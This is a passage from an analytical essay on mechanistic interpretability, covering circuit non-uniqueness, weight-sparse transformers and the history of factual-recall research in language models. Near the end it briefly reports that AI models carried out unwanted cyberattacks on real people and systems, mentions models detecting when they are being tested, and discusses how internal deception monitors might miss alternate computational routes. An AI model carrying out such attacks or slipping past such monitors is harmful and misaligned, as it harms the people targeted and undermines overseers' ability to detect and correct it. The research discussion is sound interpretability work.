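| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

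Both interpretations fit the neuron, and each leads to a different account of what the next layer does with the result.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. One can compute XOR, for instance, by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether only the first or only the second is 1. The researchers tested each proposed match by swapping activations between inputs, and accepted it only if the network always responded as the algorithm predicted. They still found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

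Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has far more tasks to learn, so it is unclear whether it would have more possible interpretations or fewer.

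### Is there a fact of the matter?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think a trained network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on what it represents. On this view, there is a fact about how the network computes XOR, even though one might conclude that there is none. Giving the same outputs as the network does not make an explanation faithful in their sense, because faithfulness depends on how closely its intermediate results match the network's activations layer by layer.

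By this standard, many of the 85 circuits may not be serious rivals. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit alone and checked only its answers. If a network has two routes to the answer, each can pass this check, and so can the two together, without contradiction. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that involved changing the network's internal states.

The neuron that adds its inputs suggests another reason for caution. It has a definite function, which is to count how many inputs are 1. "OR" and "AND" each leave out part of that function. They conflict only if we assume, as in the search, that the neuron must perform a single yes-or-no step. Warburg's and Wieland's accounts of respiration conflicted for a similar reason.

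Some conflicts may not disappear this way. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment could show which was right. Méloux and colleagues add that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. They doubt that someone who does need one could find it just by choosing the simplest, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

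Finding many explanations that fit is therefore weak evidence that there is no fact of the matter, but it is a strong reason not to trust an explanation just because it fits. Likewise, a researcher who finds parts with apparently stable functions has not yet refuted the claim that the network is integrated, because a lenient test might have accepted many other sets of parts. Sparse autoencoders raise the same worry about much larger models, since different autoencoders can find different features in the same model.

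Even a unique explanation might be too complicated for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a separate question. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalize, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. Someone who agrees with them that the explanation is unique but rejects this principle would say that the network's organization is real but that people cannot understand it.

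### Networks trained to have fewer connections

Researchers can also keep the method the same and change the network. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

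They compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense model that predicted code about equally well. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many components as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The circuits left in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those left in the dense model. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely.

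Part of the 16-fold difference comes from counting connections rather than components. If ten neurons in a dense model read from the same ten channels of the residual stream, the circuit has 100 connections, while a sparse circuit with the same components may have only a dozen. But an explanation of how the neurons work has to account for those connections, so the sparse circuit is still simpler to explain.

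One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. It is a complex localization, although Gao and colleagues don't call it one.

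Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realized that a very long list would dilute this average, and confirmed that the model then closes nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights stays the same, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. Some components in their circuits, especially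 for harder tasks, still had several unrelated roles.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares sparse and dense models at the level of single weights. It examines one of Gao and colleagues' models, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and a small dense Pythia model. Many of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an interpretation of their own, which was not true of the dense models.

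Two networks can therefore perform about equally well even when one is much easier to decompose with a given method. Since the method was the same, the difference must come from the networks. The dense network's mechanisms might really be less separable, or it might carry out much the same steps in superposition, where removing neurons and channels can't isolate them. The shared mistake about long lists suggests that some of the steps are the same.

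Gao and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, and "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to end a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same information somewhere, but they don't show that it uses the information in the same steps. Gao and colleagues had also trained the sparse model to match the dense one. They accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

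### A robot without modules

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and modularity*, argue that a simulated robot called Robby learns by trial and error and works well without modules. They repeated an experiment by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which Robby collects cans on a ten-by-ten grid. Robby has no memory and sees only its own square and the four next to it. Each of these five squares can be empty, contain a can or be a wall, so there are 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, combinations. Robby follows a list of 243 rules, one for each combination.

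The rules came from a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with random lists, tests how many cans each one collects, combines the best lists, makes a few random changes and repeats. After about 800 generations, the best lists began to do better than one that a person had written, and they eventually scored 480 points to its 440.

The winning robots sometimes leave a can in place as a marker, which makes up for their lack of memory. Robby checks the neighbouring squares for more cans and then comes back for the marker. When much of the grid is empty, Robby also follows the walls and turns inwards when it sees a can. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen could not treat the marker strategy and the route along the walls as separate modules, because both use the same rules and each works well only because of how the other works. Adding a few extra walls to the grid made the robot's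 score collapse.

Robby looks integrated by the three questions about a proposed part. Each rule specifies an action, such as "move north", for a particular situation, and the action is the same every time that situation arises. But a rule's effect on the score depends on many other rules. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also use Robby to answer Simon, arguing that systems without a hierarchy don't necessarily escape our observation. Anyone can see that Robby works and read all its rules, but it is difficult to predict how a change to one rule will affect the whole.

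Their argument still relies partly on not having found suitable modules. A system this small allows a more thorough test. Robby has seven possible actions, so each rule has six alternatives, which makes 1,458 ways to change a single rule and about a million ways to change two at once. A computer could try them all and measure how often the effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. If the large interactions fell within a few groups of rules, Robby would have modules.

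Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen claim that this kind of search can produce systems without modules, not that it usually does. They cite work by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who used simulated evolution to develop networks that compute logical functions. When the goals kept changing but always consisted of the same kinds of sub-goals, the networks tended to become modular. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen changed Robby's environment in stages, learning sped up, but this often eliminated variety too early, so the search missed the best solution to the main task.

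Like a genetic algorithm, language model training rewards results rather than tidy design, so it could produce something like Robby. However, ordinary text requires many skills in constantly changing combinations. This is closer to Kashtan and Alon's changing goals than to Robby's one job on one kind of grid, which gives some reason to expect more modules in a language model than in Robby.

### What evidence would favour each reading?

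The claim that researchers have tried the wrong parts gains support whenever a new division of the network works where an old one failed. To rule out the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, the new parts should predict the effects of interventions that researchers didn't use to choose those parts. Wimsatt points out that one can often predict where a heuristic will fail, so the pattern of failures matters too. For example, attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed. If they fail mainly on prompts where the hard part is deciding where to attend, the method is probably the cause.

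The best way to test whether networks have parts that our methods cannot find is to build known circuits into large, realistic models and see whether other researchers can recover them. If they could not, failing to find parts in an ordinary model would be little evidence that it has none. Researchers can also separate the limits of their methods from the limits of human understanding. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen suggest that a person and a computer together can understand something that the person alone cannot, if together they can work out what would happen under different conditions. If a computer found parts that accurately predicted the effects of new interventions, but no person could summarize what those parts did, the limit would be human understanding.

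The claim that no suitable parts exist is the hardest to support, because researchers can't try every division of a large network. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. Testing every pair would take about 524,000 experiments, which may be feasible, but there are more than 10<sup>23</sup> groups of ten. The evidence would therefore have to be indirect, but it would be fairly strong if methods that reliably recovered known circuits from similar networks found none in this one, and if changing one part continued to alter the contributions of many others under every division that researchers tried. Weight-sparse training offers another test. If sparse models could learn simple tasks but no sparse model, however large, could learn complex ones, complex tasks might depend on dense interactions that no choice of parts would remove.

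## Has interpretability research moved from direct localization to integrated systems?

Bechtel and Richardson's categories also form a sequence. Research can move from direct to complex localization, and sometimes on to integrated systems. If interpretability research is following the same path, its current difficulties may resemble those biochemists had before they understood what ATP does in fermentation.

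One way to check is to follow a single problem over time. Since at least 2021, researchers have studied how language models recall facts, using many methods and models. They don't use Bechtel and Richardson's categories, so the classifications below are again this report's.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons that express particular facts. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They raised each neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of "Dublin". They repeated this for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them.

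This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of about 37,000 MLP neurons. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29 percent, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent.

This is close to a direct localization, because it assigns a fact to a handful of neurons. But the number is small partly because the researchers adjusted their cutoff until the average fell between two and five. Most of the probability also remained without these neurons, so other parts of the network must contribute. And if facts about two capitals share a neuron, that neuron may have more to do with capitals in general than with either fact.

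### Causal tracing and the middle layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) assigned facts to larger parts of the network. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", then restored one activation at a time to see which ones made the model predict "Seattle" again.

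The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject ("Space Needle" in the example) recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, which is like Lashley's equipotentiality but limited to one range of layers.

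To test their hypothesis, they tried to change a fact by editing a single MLP. Their method, ROME, treats one of the MLP's weight matrices as a memory like the one for the rose and the steak. A vector *k* that identifies the subject goes in, and a vector *v* that describes its properties comes out. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME finds a new output $v_*$ that leads to "Paris" and changes the matrix *W* to

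$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying the edited weight matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix *C* summarizes the inputs that the MLP usually receives, and including it keeps the change to other memories small. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

This is a direct localization of fact storage to one kind of component in one range of layers. But recall already has two steps in this account, in which the MLPs retrieve the information and attention moves it.

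### Editing works where tracing finds little

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where causal tracing indicates a model stores it. For each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME edited the fact at that layer.

Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, their correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

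Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success then varied more for reasons other than the choice of layer, and tracing still explained at most 3.2 percent of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

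Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Because each layer adds to a running total, an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can determine the answer, but doesn't show that it normally supplies it.

This result weakens the support that ROME gave to the middle-layer hypothesis, but doesn't refute the hypothesis or make tracing useless. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, and researchers still use it. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies it to models that accept spoken questions and finds weaker but detectable localization.

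### Recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cite the mismatch between tracing and editing as one motive for asking how a model recalls facts rather than where it keeps them. They studied about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

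The first experiment blocked the last position from attending to other positions across several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the question before it receives information about the subject.

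Further experiments supported an account with three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** Early MLPs add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, nearly half of the 50 words that this vector most strongly promoted were related to the subject. Removing early MLP outputs reduced this share by about 88 percent, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.
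2. **Passing on the question.** Attention brings information about the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last position.
3. **Extraction.** Attention heads in later layers select the requested property. For 68.2 percent of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer promoted the correct answer above every other token.

Attention does more than copy in the third step. Before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector promoted. In 30 percent of extractions in GPT-2 XL, the researchers found the link between subject and answer in the weights of a single head. Attention heads therefore store some of the knowledge, which the middle-layer hypothesis did not account for.

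This is a complex localization because different components perform recognizable subtasks, and the attention heads depend on the MLPs to enrich the subject first. Doubts about a direct localization helped prompt the change from a single location to a series of steps, so the change closely follows Bechtel and Richardson's sequence. But in about a third of prompts, no attention layer extracted the answer in this sense, so the account does not cover them.

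### Recall as a sum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda examined the final step more closely in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024). They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mostly in Pythia-2.8b, and measured how much each component directly raised or lowered the logits of possible answers. They split each head's contribution by whether the information came from the subject or from the rest of the prompt.

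For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

- **Subject heads** promote facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** promote countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLPs** at the last position also promote countries in general.

None of these has to identify the answer alone. In a made-up example with only two kinds of head, the contributions might be as follows:

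| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| **Total** | **+4** | **+2** | **+2** |

The model answers "Italy" because it is the only answer that both kinds of head promote. Subject heads can also promote irrelevant facts. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan comes from.

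This newer account is also a complex localization, but its parts work side by side, like the two paths for size and last digit in addition. It makes recall look less integrated than the three-step account does, and more like an aggregate of separate contributions. In the three-step account, the last position uses the question to select a fact about the subject, whereas a relation head in Pythia-2.8b promotes countries even if the subject heads contribute nothing.

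The separation isn't complete. Chughtai and colleagues say the boundary between mixed heads and the others is somewhat arbitrary, and that in larger models the relation heads may depend more on the subject. They also did not measure how much each of the four mechanisms matters.

### Single neurons again

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) proposed a new direct localization in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or organization. The title refers to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. For each of 200 well-known entities, the researchers found the MLP neuron that was most strongly and consistently active across different prompts about that entity.

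In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, 99 percent of these neurons were in the first six layers. The researchers usually found the same neuron for Barack Obama even when they misspelled his name. When they multiplied its activation by −3, a normalized score for the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found such selective effects for 131 of the 200 entities.

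They also replaced names in questions with "X" and activated the neuron matching the name at that position. On questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3 percent of the time. When they activated another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8 percent.

The second experiment is the stronger evidence. The first multiplied the neuron's activation by −3, which reverses the neuron's contribution rather than just removing it, and this could disrupt recall even if the model could manage without the neuron. The second shows that activating the right neuron can give the model access to facts about Obama, although the researchers chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity.

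An entity cell is therefore a good candidate for a direct localization of one step, identifying the subject, although the effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models that Yona and colleagues tested. The cell doesn't localize the facts themselves, because later components still have to retrieve the name of Obama's spouse. This account is compatible with the three-step one, and Mor Geva worked on both.

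### Several layers and alternative routes

Two months later, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) came to a very different conclusion in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They asked which layers have to process a name before a model can answer a question about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers. In the layers they skipped, they substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. They skipped as many layers as possible at each step, which left a short path of layers that was enough to produce the answer.

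| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the path, counting the initial token vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, usually deeper path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Facts for which part of one path could replace part of the other | 35.4% | 32.8% |

No single layer was enough for most facts, and the final vector at the name was often not enough either. In Llama 3.1 8B, when the earlier layers held information about the wrong person, giving that vector to all later layers failed to produce the answer for 44.5 percent of facts. Later positions must therefore sometimes collect information from the name at several stages.

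Of these accounts, this one comes closest to describing an integrated system, because each layer's contribution often depends on what other layers have done. But alternative paths are evidence of degeneracy, not integration. The combined paths also suggest some separability, because later layers in one path can sometimes use the output of early layers in another.

Hochman and colleagues don't say what each layer in a path does, so we can't tell whether the layers have identifiable subtasks. They also note that a model may not normally use the alternative paths. Forcing it to use them shows what the model can do, much as ablating name-mover heads shows what the backup heads can do.

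The two 2026 studies could both be right, because an entity cell might start a process that several later layers complete. This explanation is harder to reconcile with one result from Hochman and colleagues, who could recover the entity's full name from the vectors along only about 13 percent of the main paths in Llama 3.1 8B and 9 percent in Qwen3 8B. A model may retrieve a fact without first clearly representing whom it concerns, or it may represent the person in a form that their method can't turn back into a name.

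### Did the whole field follow this order?

Research on factual recall moved from direct to complex localization between 2021 and 2023, but it did not then settle on an integrated system. By 2024 one account had made the contributions to recall look more independent, and by 2026 researchers were proposing both single neurons and routes through many layers as explanations.

Other topics overlap in the same way. This table places some well-known claims by the year in which researchers published them:

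| Year | One part or one kind of part | Several parts with different roles |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sentiment neuron | |
| 2020–2021 | Knowledge neurons | Curve circuits; two-step induction |
| 2022 | Middle-layer storage of facts | Indirect-object circuit |
| 2023 | Copy-suppression head | Three-step factual recall |
| 2024 | Refusal direction; retrieval heads | Factual recall as a sum |
| 2025 | Heads for "cognitive" functions | Attribution graphs |
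| 2026 | Entity cells | Alternative paths for facts |

Some of this evidence supports a progression. Researchers found the sentiment neuron before the circuits, and attribution graphs include many more parts than the early circuits did. Later studies also often found that several parts were involved in an ability that earlier studies had assigned to one. For example, refusal was first attributed to a single direction, but later work found that it may involve several.

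But Chris Olah and colleagues described circuits with several parts in 2020, before the work on knowledge neurons, and researchers kept making claims about single heads and directions long afterwards. A list of examples can't show how common each kind of claim was, but it does show that one kind didn't replace the other. Researchers seem to start again with direct localization whenever they study a new ability or a new kind of part. This pattern fits Bechtel and Richardson's account of single research problems better than it fits a history of the whole field.

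The comparison with biochemistry has another weakness. Biochemists could use results from muscle to correct their account of yeast because the reactions are nearly the same in both. The studies of factual recall used BERT, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama and Qwen, which may not all recall facts in the same way. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs are important for storing facts in GPT-type models, but that attention matters more in Qwen-type models. Some of the apparent progress from one category to another may come from studying different networks rather than from understanding them better.

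### What do researchers now aim for?

Interpretability researchers could also give up on decomposing neural networks and conclude that the networks are integrated systems. Some recent statements by researchers might look like that conclusion.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from many companies and universities, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components. Neurons and attention heads often have several unrelated roles, and some representations may extend across layers. They also criticize the main alternative, sparse autoencoders and related methods. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

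They call how to divide a network correctly a central problem, but do not conclude that networks have no suitable parts. They recommend developing better theories of what features are and building models that are easier to decompose from the start. This combines Ylikoski's advice to keep decomposing with the diagnosis that researchers have been using the wrong parts.

Later that year, one of the largest interpretability teams turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that they now try to solve particular safety problems directly, choose problems that suit their skills, and measure their progress with experiments. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 can tell that it is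 being tested. Researchers can investigate that question without explaining the rest of the model.

Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to aim to understand neural networks fully by "decomposing them into interpretable components" and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

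Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can't rely as much on reading it. Claude and other models have also carried out unwanted cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators want to know what led to them.

The two teams justify their new priorities by what would help with safety, and these reasons would apply whether the networks were integrated or decomposable. Biochemists treated fermentation as integrated because they had found that early reactions need ATP and NAD<sup>+</sup> from later ones. Neither team bases its new priorities on a comparable discovery about how the parts of a language model depend on one another, so the change leaves open whether the networks are integrated.

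The new goals also don't require as detailed a localization. Anthropic reported in October 2026 on an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens can reveal an intermediate result that the model is using, without identifying which heads or neurons produced it. A developer who wants to detect deception might need only one reliable internal sign of it, even if deception involves hundreds of components.

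But how a network is organized still matters for such a monitor. Some models can reach the same result by more than one route, as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can when they recall facts. A sign that is reliable for one route may then be absent from another, so the developers would have to find out what the routes have in common or monitor each one.
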